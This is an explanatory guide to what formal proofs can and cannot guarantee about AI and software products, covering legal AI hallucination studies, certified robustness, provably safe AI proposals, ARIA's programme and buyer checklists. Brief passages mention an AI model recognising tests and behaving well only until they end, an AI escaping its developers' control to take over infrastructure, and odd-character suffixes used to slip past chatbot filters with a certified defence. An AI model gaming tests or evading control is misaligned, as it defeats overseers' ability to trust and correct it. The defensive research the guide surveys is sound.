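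| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI | About 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a legal database. But the two Thomson Reuters tools answered fewer questions, and the answers they gave were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

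The companies could make their claims partly because they never settled on a definition of hallucination. LexisNexis's promise covered only "linked legal citations", and a link can lead to a real case that has nothing to do with the answer. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it offered a real case by another judge. Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of what the courts had decided in several real cases. Such errors are harder to catch than an invented case, because a lawyer has to read the source to find them. LexisNexis later said that its promise was "not perfection", but that all linked citations were free of hallucinations.

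These rates describe products from 2024, and the tools and the AI models behind them have changed since. A later test by the benchmarking company Vals AI, *VLAIR* (2025), used 200 questions about US law to compare three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with ChatGPT and a group of lawyers. According to a press release on Business Wire about Alexi's results, Alexi scored 80 percent for accuracy and the lawyers 71 percent. All four AI products scored within four points of each other, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's latest benchmark finds legal and general AI now outperform lawyers* (2025), so the specialist tools had little advantage over ChatGPT.

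Vals AI used different questions and scoring, so its results don't show how much hallucination rates have fallen since 2024. They also don't cover the companies that Magesh and colleagues tested. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that one or more of the big vendors took the test but withheld their scores.

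## Can a company prove that an AI model will behave safely?

No company has proved that a general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, will behave safely in every situation. Logical checks like Amazon's examine a chatbot's answers one at a time, while a proof of safe behavior would have to cover every answer in advance. Researchers have managed this only for narrow properties, mostly of small neural networks. (A neural network is the web of simple calculations inside a modern AI model.)

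### Proofs that a classification will not change

A neural network that recognizes road signs may mistake a stop sign for a speed limit after changes to the image that are too small for a person to notice. Researchers can rule this out around one image by proving a property called local robustness:

> For every image within a set distance of this one, the network gives the same classification.

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers that record the color of each pixel. To measure the distance between two images, researchers usually square the difference between each pair of corresponding numbers, add up the squares and take the square root.

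Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, describe a method that works even for fairly large networks. A computer makes many copies of the image and adds random noise to each. The network classifies every copy, and the most common classification wins. The winner cannot change within this distance of the original image:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

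Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning classification, and p_B is the probability for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 90 percent becomes 1.28 and 10 percent becomes −1.28.

Suppose color values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the network classifies 90 percent of the noisy copies as stop signs and 10 percent as speed limit signs. Then R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64.

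The formula works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. For any network, a change of distance d can lower the winner's position on the bell curve by at most d/σ and raise the runner-up's by at most the same amount. At a distance of 0.64, d/σ is 1.28, so both positions could reach 0, which means 50 percent each. At any shorter distance, "stop sign" still wins.

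A distance of 0.64 is small. A typical test image has 224 by 224 pixels with three color values each, or 150,528 numbers.

| Change to the image | Distance | Covered by the guarantee? |
|---|---|---|
| One color value changes by half its range | 0.50 | Yes |
| Every value in a patch of 10 by 10 pixels changes by 5 percent of its range | 0.87 | No |
| Every value in the image changes by 1/255, the smallest step in a standard image file | 1.52 | No |

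The network may still classify the last two images correctly, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also doesn't cover rain, an unusual camera angle or a different stop sign, and each new image needs its own calculation.

The theorem also doesn't require the classification to be right. A network that labels every image a stop sign is robust, just as a program that always returns an empty list satisfies a weak specification for sorting. Researchers therefore report how often a classification is both correct and guaranteed to be robust. Cohen and colleagues achieved this on 49 percent of images in a standard test, for changes within a distance of 0.5.

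A buyer should also check whether the guarantee covers the product as shipped. It applies to the vote over noisy copies, so a company that ships the network without the vote can't rely on it. Because the computer estimates the probabilities from a sample, the result comes with a confidence level, such as 99.9 percent.

Rounding errors have broken some of these guarantees. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found images that a network misclassified after a verification tool had ruled out such errors. Voráček and Hein (2023), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, built an example in which a classifier was guaranteed to be correct within a distance of 1.26 from an input, yet misclassified another input 0.8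 away. They also offered a repair that takes hardly any extra time, so a buyer can reasonably ask whether a vendor's tool accounts for rounding.

### How large a network the tools can handle

Other tools analyze the network's calculations directly instead of sampling. Many networks consist of units that output 0 when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Each unit therefore has two modes, so a network with 300 units has up to 2^300 combinations, a 91-digit number. A verification tool has to rule out most of them without trying each one.

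In 2017, Katz and colleagues used a tool called Reluplex to prove properties of experimental 300-unit networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions. These networks take only five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so engineers could state properties that matter for safety. One was that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. This is much closer to what people mean by "safe" than local robustness is, but the proof assumes that the sensors are right and covers only the network's advice.

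Newer tools, such as α,β-CROWN, can analyze image classifiers with millions of parameters (the numbers set during training). Large general-purpose AI models have hundreds of billions or more. Better tools may narrow that gap, but engineers would still lack a specification to check the model against. They can define "directly ahead and approaching" with a few numbers, but nobody has defined a harmful answer in a similar way.

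### Mobileye's safe distance

Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, avoids that problem by proving things about driving rules instead of neural networks. Its researchers Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set out the rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. The rule for following another car requires a gap of at least:

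d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

The rear car travels at speed v and the front car at speed w. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at rate B. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates at rate a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b. If the formula gives a negative result, the required gap is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 meters per second (72 km/h). The response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s², and the front car brakes at 8 m/s².

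1. While responding, the rear car covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² = 10.4 meters and speeds up to 21.5 meters per second.
2. It then needs 21.5²/(2 × 4) = 57.8 meters to stop.
3. The front car stops in 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 meters.
4. The required gap is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 meters.

If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead, it stops in 20 meters, and the required gap grows to 48.2 meters. A rear car that had left 43.2 meters and braked at only 4 m/s² would hit it at about 23 km/h. The theorem would still be true, because it assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s².

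The rear car's own brakes matter even more. On a slippery road where it can brake at only 3 m/s², the original example would require a gap of about 62 meters. Someone has to choose these values, and cautious ones require long gaps, which other drivers tend to cut into. A regulator should ask which values a company uses in each kind of weather and what evidence supports them.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues promise that a car following the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety will never cause a crash, and the rules define what it means to cause one. They don't promise that the car will never be in a crash, because no driver can guarantee that. A car boxed in on a highway, for example, can't escape if a neighboring car swerves into it. A court might define blame differently than the rules do, and passengers also care about crashes that are somebody else's fault.

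The promise also depends on the car's sensors. If a neural network fails to detect the car in front or misjudges its distance, the formula gives the wrong gap. For sensing, the Mobileye researchers propose statistical testing and overlapping sensor systems rather than a proof.

### Proposals for provably safe AI

Some researchers want proofs that cover far more than driving rules. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the only way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly any task. They respond to a scenario from the Center for AI Safety's *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, in which a terrorist group uses AGI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. To stop such an attack, Tegmark and Omohundro want AI models to release only designs that are provably safe for humans.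 DNA machines and drones would not operate without a proof of safety, and computer chips would not run uncertified AI programs.

The hardware would enforce the rules, so even a hostile AI could not get around them. Tegmark and Omohundro write that "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible." This is true only if the proof relies on an accurate model of the hardware, because a real device may allow actions that the model rules out.

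Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a more general scheme with three parts. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are among its authors. An AI system that balances a power grid could serve as an example:

| Part | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings | Predicts how generators, power lines and demand respond to each command |
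| Safety specification | Defines which outcomes are acceptable | Keeps the chance of a blackout below a set limit |
| Verifier | Checks that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model | Produces a proof that the commands keep the chance below the limit |

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing is inadequate when people or other AI systems are trying to defeat the safeguards, because an attacker may find a dangerous input that the testers missed. An AI model might also recognize a test and behave well only until it is over. A proof can cover inputs that no tester thought of, but only if the world model includes what the attacker does.

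The scheme also allows a specification to limit the probability of harm instead of forbidding harm altogether, and it grades verifiers on a scale whose lowest level gives no quantitative guarantee. A company that calls its product "guaranteed safe" should therefore say which level it has reached.

### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

In 2024 Andrew Dickson published a detailed critique of both proposals, and Omohundro answered it at length. Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to mathematical descriptions, as Fetzer had argued about computer programs. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to check its onboard software for internal faults, but they had no proof that it would land safely. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly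 a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 percent to 40 percent.

Omohundro replied that engineers already build bridges that last for centuries, using models they know are reliable within certain limits. A proof assistant could check that a new bridge follows every design rule, which would be useful because anyone could confirm the proof without trusting the designer. But the proof wouldn't show that the rules produce safe bridges. The evidence for that comes from physics, experiments and long experience.

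Another participant in the discussion pointed out that those rules are written for honest builders. Someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could follow them all and exploit whatever they left out. This is a serious problem for Omohundro, who wants to defend against hostile AI. He agreed that today's engineering rules probably wouldn't withstand such an attacker. He wants proofs that cover every attack open to a specified class of attackers, though someone would still have to specify that class correctly.

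One of Omohundro's own examples shows how hard that is. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same memory cells over and over until nearby cells change their contents. A proof that treats memory as a perfect store of 0s and 1s can't rule this out, because the attack uses the electrical behavior of the chip. Omohundro proposes a more detailed model that includes the electrical effect. That would deal with Rowhammer, but engineers could add the effect to the model only after somebody had discovered it.

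#### A DNA machine that needs permission

Dickson doubts that anyone can prove a DNA sequence harmless. To predict what a new virus would do, he argues, researchers would have to simulate a human body, with its roughly 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell. Researchers would also need detailed measurements of a real body to start the simulation, but a multi-year project at Google had mapped only about a millionth of a human brain.

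Omohundro replied that he had something much simpler in mind. The DNA machine would make only sequences that carried a digital signature from an approved authority, and it would erase its secret keys if anyone tampered with it. The theorem would then be roughly:

> The machine never makes a sequence that lacks a valid signature.

This is a reasonable thing to try to prove, since it is mostly about software and cryptography, and Dickson's objection about simulating the human body doesn't apply. But the theorem is no longer about harm. A committee decides which sequences are safe, and it could approve a dangerous one by mistake. A terrorist could also use an older machine without the lock, or tamper in a way the sensors don't detect. A company selling such a machine could honestly advertise a verified lock, but not a machine that provably can't make a dangerous virus.

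#### Failure rates instead of certainty

Omohundro suggested that better-verified designs might prevent disasters like the 2024 destruction of Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge by a container ship that had lost electrical power. A critic asked how anyone could prove that a ship won't lose power. A proof based on a simple circuit diagram would be easy but worthless, because the diagram assumes that power supplies never fail. A model of every physical process in the ship would be impossibly complex.

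Omohundro conceded that nobody can prevent physical failures in general. He wants to limit their probability and the damage they do. This makes the proposal more realistic, but the limit depends on measured failure rates, which a proof assistant can't check.

Dickson thinks such limits are of little interest for the worst threats. If a DNA machine had a 1 percent chance of producing a deadly virus on each attempt, an attacker could keep trying. After 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 63 percent. He is right about that case, but his argument doesn't extend to every use of AI. Aviation and power companies already work with very low failure rates, and a sound limit on the probability of a blackout would be valuable even if it wasn't zero.

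#### Whether the proof is about this machine

Even with a perfect proof, a customer would still need to know whether the machine in front of them matches the one described. Dickson thinks checking this would require continuous physical inspections. He considers the problem worse for a chatbot on the internet, because he believes the customer has no way to tell which system is answering.

Attestation, in which a chip signs a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, is a partial answer for chatbots. It can connect a proof to a particular AI model if the customer trusts the chip's manufacturer. But it can't show that a drone's motors work or that a DNA machine contains the parts in its design, so Dickson's objection is strongest for physical products.

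#### What an argument from logic can guarantee

Omohundro also cited the logician Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that if a system has a safety property, a formal proof of it must exist. But the theorem guarantees a proof only for statements that hold in every possible situation consistent with the axioms. Nobody has a complete set of axioms for a hospital, a city or a person using a chatbot, so a system could be safe in practice even if its safety can't be proved from the axioms engineers have. Another of Gödel's theorems implies that even for ordinary programs, some true statements can't be proved from a given set of axioms.

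#### How much AI has helped since

Dickson expected advances in AI to come too late to overcome these problems. Omohundro cited experts who expected that by 2026 AI would prove theorems as well as someone with a PhD. The experts were right, as the enormous AI-written proofs about ordinary software show.

Dickson had already accepted that AI would probably help with proving. He had doubts about the earlier steps of building a model and writing a specification. AI has since become better at both steps for software, but nobody has modeled the human body well enough to prove a virus harmless. Faster proving has therefore helped much more with the kind of infrastructure Omohundro emphasized in his replies than with the broader promises in his paper with Tegmark.

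Ordinary software has similar gaps between what people want, the specification, the program and physical reality, as Zac Hatfield-Dodds notes in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. A chatbot is even harder to verify because its program consists mostly of numbers set during training, which no engineer wrote to meet a specification.

### Where the UK's Safeguarded AI programme stands

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs with £59 million. Dalrymple designed it and led it at first. Its current director, Nora Ammann, writes in the programme's *Safeguarded AI* thesis that it originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that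 checks what the AI does.

The plan has changed a great deal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that AI was improving faster than he had expected. The programme had planned to fund a team to develop specialized AI, but he now expected ordinary AI models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA canceled the team's funding and moved the £18 million to tools for modeling and proof.

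ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects in physical settings, though the first round continued. One first-round project concerns the supply of medicines. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the project's researchers interviewed more than 80 people in the industry while building their models, which gives some idea of how much work comes before any proof.

By May 2026 Ammann thought timely international agreement on a gatekeeper was less likely, and the programme had turned first to cybersecurity. ARIA invited teams to build verified components for critical systems, and other teams to attack them. Dalrymple, who is now an adviser, had suggested a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. These goals are useful, but they concern software that defends against attackers, not the behavior of an AI model.

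The programme still funds research on systems that contain neural networks. One approach is to look for a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. For example, suppose engineers can define a number that measures how far a power grid is from its stable state, and can prove that the neural network's commands always reduce it. The grid must then keep moving toward that state. AI can search for a suitable measure, and a small checking program can confirm that it works. The result still depends on the model of the grid.

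The programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann lists several unsolved problems. One of them, which Dickson also raised as an objection, is how an outsider can know that a proof belongs to a given system. A company that takes part in Safeguarded AI can't cite its participation as evidence that its products are safe. It would need a theorem about the particular product.

### What has been proved about general-purpose AI models

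The published proofs that come closest to covering a chatbot are about either a much smaller model of the same type or the software around the chatbot. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained very small transformers, the type of neural network inside most chatbots, to pick the largest of a few numbers. They proved that each one would be right at least a certain share of the time.

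Four numbers from 0 to 63 give about 17 million possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. A chatbot that recognizes 100,000 words and word fragments has 10^50 possible messages that are just ten words or fragments long, which is too many to try. Gross and colleagues therefore looked for shorter proofs based on an understanding of how the network works. These proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, partly because small errors that the researchers could not explain added up. Nobody has extended such a proof to a full-sized chatbot.

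Researchers have also proved things about filters that screen a chatbot's messages. Attackers sometimes get past a filter by adding a string of odd characters to a harmful request. Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, describe a defense against this:

1. The system checks the whole message with the filter.
2. It removes the last word or fragment and checks again, and repeats this up to a set limit, such as 20 times.
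3. It blocks the message if the filter objects to any version.

If the attacker added no more than 20 fragments at the end, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the system is certain to block the message if the filter would have blocked the original. This guarantee holds against a real attack, but the filter is an AI model and may not recognize the original request as harmful. An attacker could also reword the request. The defense can also block innocent messages. For example, "How do I make a bomb calorimeter?" is a question about laboratory equipment, but it becomes alarming without its last word.

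Much of the recent work aims to secure the computers that run AI models. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project funded by Safeguarded AI that is building verified software for serving chatbots. Many customers' questions may pass through the same chip, so a fault could reveal one customer's data to another or shut down the service. A proof could rule out some of these faults, but it would not show that the chatbot's answers are true or harmless.

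Verified infrastructure could also help contain an AI model that misbehaves. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* suggests that an AI model that escaped its developers' control might find it harder to take over if power grids were better protected. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks formal verification ninth in importance on its research agenda. It defines the goal as guarantees that AI systems and their infrastructure "behave exactly as intended", which is far more than anyone can prove about a chatbot. It acknowledges that verification can't eliminate all risks, but argues that securing only the parts of a system that people can define formally would still leave AI agents fewer ways to exploit it.

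Expert opinion can help a buyer judge what may become possible. In 2026, for example, Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving surveyed specialists in formal methods. But experts' optimism about the field is no substitute for a theorem about a company's own product.

For now, a company can get a useful guarantee by making an AI model that hasn't been proved safe act only through a small program that the company can verify. Suppose an AI agent pays a firm's invoices through a program that limits total payments to £500 a day. Engineers could prove that the program never exceeds the limit, whatever the agent outputs. They would also need to show that the agent has no other way to send money. The firm would then know the most it could lose in a day, though the agent might still pay £400 to a fraudster.

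## What should a buyer ask to see, and how can it be checked?

A buyer can check a claim of proof in stages, starting with questions that take almost no effort. Some claims fail within minutes, and few purchases justify the weeks of expert work that the most thorough checks require. The table lists what to ask for, roughly from least to most effort.

| What to ask for | What it shows | How it can mislead | What a refusal may mean |
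|---|---|---|---|
| Scope statement | What the vendor claims, in full | It may describe an older version or a plan | Nobody at the company has worked out what the proof covers |
| List of what the proof leaves out | Where other safeguards have to take over | It may name remote risks and omit likely ones | The vendor fears that the list would cost it sales |
| Theorem statements and their definitions | What the vendor proved | A reassuring name can hide a weak definition | The theorem is much narrower than the brochure |
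| Axioms and hypotheses | What the proof assumes | A clean list of axioms can sit beside impossible hypotheses | Some proofs are unfinished |
| Trusted base | What the buyer has to trust without proof | It may omit translators and build scripts | The vendor has never listed it |
| Map of verified and unverified code | Which parts have proofs | "90 percent verified" may leave out the part that attackers can reach | The verified part is small |
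| History of bugs | Where faults have occurred | An empty list may mean that nobody looked | Past bugs contradict the claim |
| Build instructions and the log of a full proof run | Whether the proofs pass for this version | The build may skip slow proofs | The proofs no longer pass |
| Reports by outside reviewers and testers | What independent people found | The vendor may have chosen the reviewer and the questions | A reviewer found problems, or there was no review |

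A vendor may reasonably refuse to show code that contains trade secrets, or a proof that would reveal an unfixed bug to attackers. But neither reason explains refusing to list what the proof leaves out.

### Minutes: getting the claim in writing

The buyer can start with an email:

> Which property have you proved about which version of which program, for which inputs, under which assumptions, and with which tool? What could go wrong that the proof does not cover?

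The buyer should ask an engineer, because sales staff may not know the answer. Giving only the number of lines of proof, or the name of a respected proof assistant, doesn't answer the question. Every proof has limits, so anyone who answers "nothing" to the second question probably doesn't understand the proof.

Before reading the answer, the buyer should write down the failures that would hurt it most. If the proved property wouldn't prevent any of them, even a correct proof is not a reason to buy the product.

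### Hours: reading the theorem and finding its edges

A theorem statement is usually far shorter than its proof. The buyer can ask the vendor to explain the statement in plain language on a call and to give an example input that meets all the hypotheses.

An engineer can use the map of verified code to trace one piece of outside data, such as a customer's message, from where it enters the product to where it leaves, and mark which steps have proofs. This is more informative than the percentage of code that is verified. The buyer should also ask how the vendor made the map. A map that software generates from the latest proof run is more reliable than one edited by hand, as the status table for libcrux is.

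In a bug history, where the bugs occurred matters more than how many there were. Bugs in unverified code are normal and show where to test. Repeated mistakes in specifications are more worrying, because the proofs may have confirmed the wrong behavior.

### Days: rebuilding the product

A competent programmer who isn't a logician can do most of this work:

1. Start with a clean computer and download the exact versions of the code, the proofs and the tools.
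2. Turn off any setting that skips proofs or reuses saved results, run the full check and keep the log.
3. List the axioms. For a Lean proof, run comparator against a theorem statement that the buyer trusts.
4. Build the program from the same source code.
5. Compare its fingerprint with that of the program the vendor delivered.

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from every byte of a file. If two fingerprints match, the files are almost certainly identical. A mismatch may be harmless, because many build tools insert the date or a folder name, but the vendor should be able to explain it. If the theorem is about source code, a match shows that the source compiles to the delivered program, though the buyer still has to trust the compiler. If the theorem is about machine code, the engineer can compare the delivered file directly with the bytes in the theorem.

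The first step fails if the vendor hasn't recorded every version, as happened with SP1 Hypercube. Gunton recommends that vendors also record which edition of the official standard they used, since standards change too.

If the product runs only on the vendor's servers, the buyer has no file to compare. Attestation can partly replace that comparison if the vendor offers it.

### Weeks: paying for outside experts

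In the last stage, one or two experts read the specification and judge whether it describes what the buyer needs. Meanwhile, testers attack the parts without proofs, starting with the code that handles outside data before it reaches the verified part. Testing can be inexpensive, as it was for SP1 and lean-zip.

The buyer should choose the experts and agree in advance that it will see their full reports. It should also tell them which failures it fears, because a reviewer who knows only the vendor's specification can't notice that the specification omits something the buyer cares about.

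### When the code is secret

Many vendors won't publish their source code, but an expert can inspect it under a confidentiality agreement, rebuild the product at the vendor's office and report the fingerprint of the program that the proofs cover. The buyer can then check its own copy against that fingerprint without seeing the code. The agreement must allow the expert to tell the buyer about every assumption and omission, because the buyer can't judge the vendor's claim from a "pass" alone.

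A vendor with many customers may prefer to pay an accredited laboratory for a single evaluation. The best-known scheme is Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. *Introduction to Common Criteria for developers, evaluators and certifiers* (Persson, 2024) explains that the standard gives independent evaluations a common set of requirements, so buyers can compare the results.

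The vendor first writes a document called the security target, which defines the functions that the laboratory will examine. The laboratory then works to an evaluation assurance level (EAL). Common Criteria (2022) defines seven:

| Level | Official name | Formal mathematics required |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 to EAL4 | From "functionally tested" to "methodically designed, tested and reviewed" | None |
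| EAL5 | "Semi-formally designed and tested" | None, but the design must use a restricted notation |
| EAL6 | "Semi-formally verified design and tested" | A formal model of selected security policies |
| EAL7 | "Formally verified design and tested" | The same, plus a formal specification and a formal high-level design |

Even at EAL7, "verified" refers to the design, and the level doesn't require a machine-checked proof about the program's code. But the laboratory must confirm all the developer's tests and look for weaknesses that a highly capable attacker could exploit, which provides evidence that a proof alone does not.

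A product with a higher level may not be safer. TechTarget's *Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL)* (2014) points out that two products may have different security functions in their security targets. A vendor could also get a high level for a small component and use it to advertise the whole system. The buyer should read the security target before the certificate, and be especially careful if a vendor claims EAL7 for a large product, since Common Criteria limits the practical use of that level to products with tightly focused security functions.

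### How aviation gives credit for proofs

In aviation, the software standard DO-178C sets objectives that a developer must meet with evidence. RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-333, defines how those objectives change when the developer uses formal methods. According to NASA, developers can now get credit for a proof without first justifying formal methods as an alternative to the usual approach.

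The rules for giving credit to formal methods are strict. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (Joyce, 2011) describes the expectation that formal methods should be "at least as good as" the conventional approach. AbsInt, which sells analysis tools, says in *Relation to safety standards* that an analysis counts as formal only if it never reports that a property holds when it doesn't. It adds that formal methods can fully satisfy some objectives, while others need further verification. The proof tool may need scrutiny too, and researchers working for NASA have simulated the process of qualifying one for aviation use.

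Adoption was slow at first. NASA commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to write worked examples, and NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* presents them as an aid to developers and regulators. Moy (2017), who worked for the tool vendor AdaCore, reported in *Formal program verification in avionics certification* that no certification project had yet acknowledged using the supplement. He blamed a lack of agreement about how to apply it.

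Buyers in other industries can also match each proof to an objective. A vendor that claims to have replaced some tests with a proof should say which tests, and show that the proof covers everything those tests covered.

### A proof covers one version

A small change to the code can invalidate a proof. Bhargavan calls proofs "living artifacts" because verified code may lose its guarantees when somebody modifies it. A new compiler or operating system can also affect those guarantees, even if the product's code stays the same, because it changes the trusted base.

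Official certificates are also limited to particular versions and hardware. For example, one of Apple's documents for a US government security validation applies to version 12.0 of its cryptographic software on Apple's own chips.

The buyer should ask for a new proof log with each release. If a release fixes a bug that attackers can exploit in the current version, the buyer should normally install it without waiting for the new proof, and give the vendor a deadline to finish the proof.

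### How Apple documented its cryptographic proofs

Apple's account of verifying corecrypto, the cryptographic library in its operating systems, is a good test of these questions. In May 2026 Apple published *A blueprint for formal verification of Apple corecrypto* together with code and proofs. The property is that Apple's code for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two methods that libcrux also includes, computes what the official standards define. Apple's engineers proved it in several steps:

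1. They rewrote the C code by hand in Cryptol, a language for describing cryptography.
2. They used a tool called SAW to verify that the Cryptol version matches the C code.
3. A translator turned the Cryptol version into a form that the proof assistant Isabelle can use.
4. The engineers translated the official standards into Isabelle by hand.
5. They proved in Isabelle that the two match, which took more than 50,000 proof steps.
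6. They proved that each routine hand-written for Apple's processors does the same as the C routine it replaces.

Apple describes the whole chain, so a reviewer can see where to look for mistakes. A mistake in the first step would normally make the second step fail. A mistake in the fourth step is more dangerous because no tool can compare the Isabelle version with a standard written in English. An expert should therefore read the Isabelle version first, then the translator from the third step, which its developer has also released, according to Galois' *Announcing Isabelle support for SAW*.

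Apple discloses important limits besides its trust in the compiler. SAW could not cover every message size for ML-DSA, so Apple relied partly on ordinary testing. It also used testing rather than proof to look for leaks of secret information, for example through the time a calculation takes. Apple also describes bugs, including a missing step in an early version of ML-DSA that could, in rare cases, have produced wrong output without existing tests detecting it.

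Apple's account has weaknesses. Its title refers to corecrypto as a whole, but the new proofs cover two of the library's many methods. The account doesn't explain how to confirm that the copy on an iPhone came from the published source code. Apple also claims the "strongest known correctness results" for any widely used version of these methods, but a buyer can't confirm that by rerunning Apple's proofs. Privacy Guides' *Apple Publishes Source Code for Their Cryptography on GitHub* (2026) notes that the code is public but not open source, which restricts what people may do with it but still lets experts inspect it. Even so, an outsider could write most of the scope statement from Apple's account, which is rare.

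### A true guarantee with a weak setting

A guarantee can be correct and still offer little protection because of one number in it. Apple provides an older example of this problem, from differential privacy. This is a mathematical definition of privacy that companies usually meet by adding random noise to data or statistics. It requires that

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

Here D₁ and D₂ are two sets of data that differ only in one person's information, M is the noisy calculation, and S is any set of possible results. The formula limits how much more likely a result can become because of that person's data, and the limit depends on ε (epsilon), called the privacy loss. The table shows how far the results could raise somebody's belief that a certain fact about you is true, if they started out thinking the chance was 50 percent.

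| ε | Largest change in the odds | Highest possible suspicion afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% |
| 6 | About 400 times | 99.8% |
| 16 | About 8.9 million times | Over 99.9999% |

A company could truthfully advertise "mathematically guaranteed privacy" for any row.

In 2016 Apple announced that it would use differential privacy when collecting some customer data, such as which emojis people typed, but it didn't publish its values of ε. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked them out by reading configuration files and watching the software run. Each piece of data had a privacy loss of only 1 or 2. But losses add up when a person sends more data, and Apple's settings allowed a total of 16 per day across four features. This allowance reset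 every day, so the total loss could grow without limit.

One of the four features did not yet seem to work on Macs, so the actual maximum was 6 per day there and 14 on iPhones. Many people would have lost less. Apple sent the data without names or device numbers, which may have made it harder to combine one person's reports. Tang and colleagues praised Apple for using the method at all, but wanted it to publish its settings and let users change them. They also noticed that a later version of the Mac software doubled the number of new words Apple could collect from a person each day, which a customer who had checked only the earlier version would not have known.

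The US standards agency NIST has since published a guide to judging such claims, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that nobody can ever re-identify a person in a database. In the guide's draft, Near and Darais (2023) arrange the parts of a guarantee in a pyramid, with the value of ε at the top and how the company collects the data at the bottom. Each part depends on those below it. For example, the noise in the published statistics doesn't protect people if thieves steal the original data.

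The draft reports a consensus that an ε of 1 or less gives strong privacy in most cases, although many companies have used values up to 20. It also covers what the guarantee protects, which it calls the unit of privacy. A guarantee for each taxi trip, for instance, can hide a single journey but still reveal where a regular passenger lives. A limit that resets daily, like Apple's, can hide what someone did on one day but not their daily habits. Near and Darais hope that certification will eventually spare non-experts from judging these details.

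When a theorem contains a number, the buyer should similarly ask what value the vendor has set, who can change it and whether it resets.

### An invented claim, from brochure to verdict

Suppose a company called Brightpurse sells an AI agent that pays invoices. Its brochure reads, "Mathematically proven safe. Brightpurse can never overspend." A wholesaler considering the agent wants to limit its losses to £500 in a day if something goes wrong.

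The wholesaler emails the two questions, and an engineer replies:

> The payment gateway in version 3.1 never approves more than the customer's limit in one calendar day, whatever the AI agent requests. Lean's kernel checked the proof. We assume that the clock and the database work correctly. The proof does not cover whether an invoice is genuine.

"Safe" here means that the agent stays within a daily spending limit. The wholesaler mostly fears fake invoices, which the proof does nothing to detect, but a limit on its losses is still useful. It asks what the limit is, learns that the standard setting is £50,000 a day, and requests £500 instead. It also notices that the limit resets at midnight, so the agent could spend £500 at 11:59 p.m. and another £500 two minutes later without contradicting the theorem. The wholesaler decides to accept that risk.

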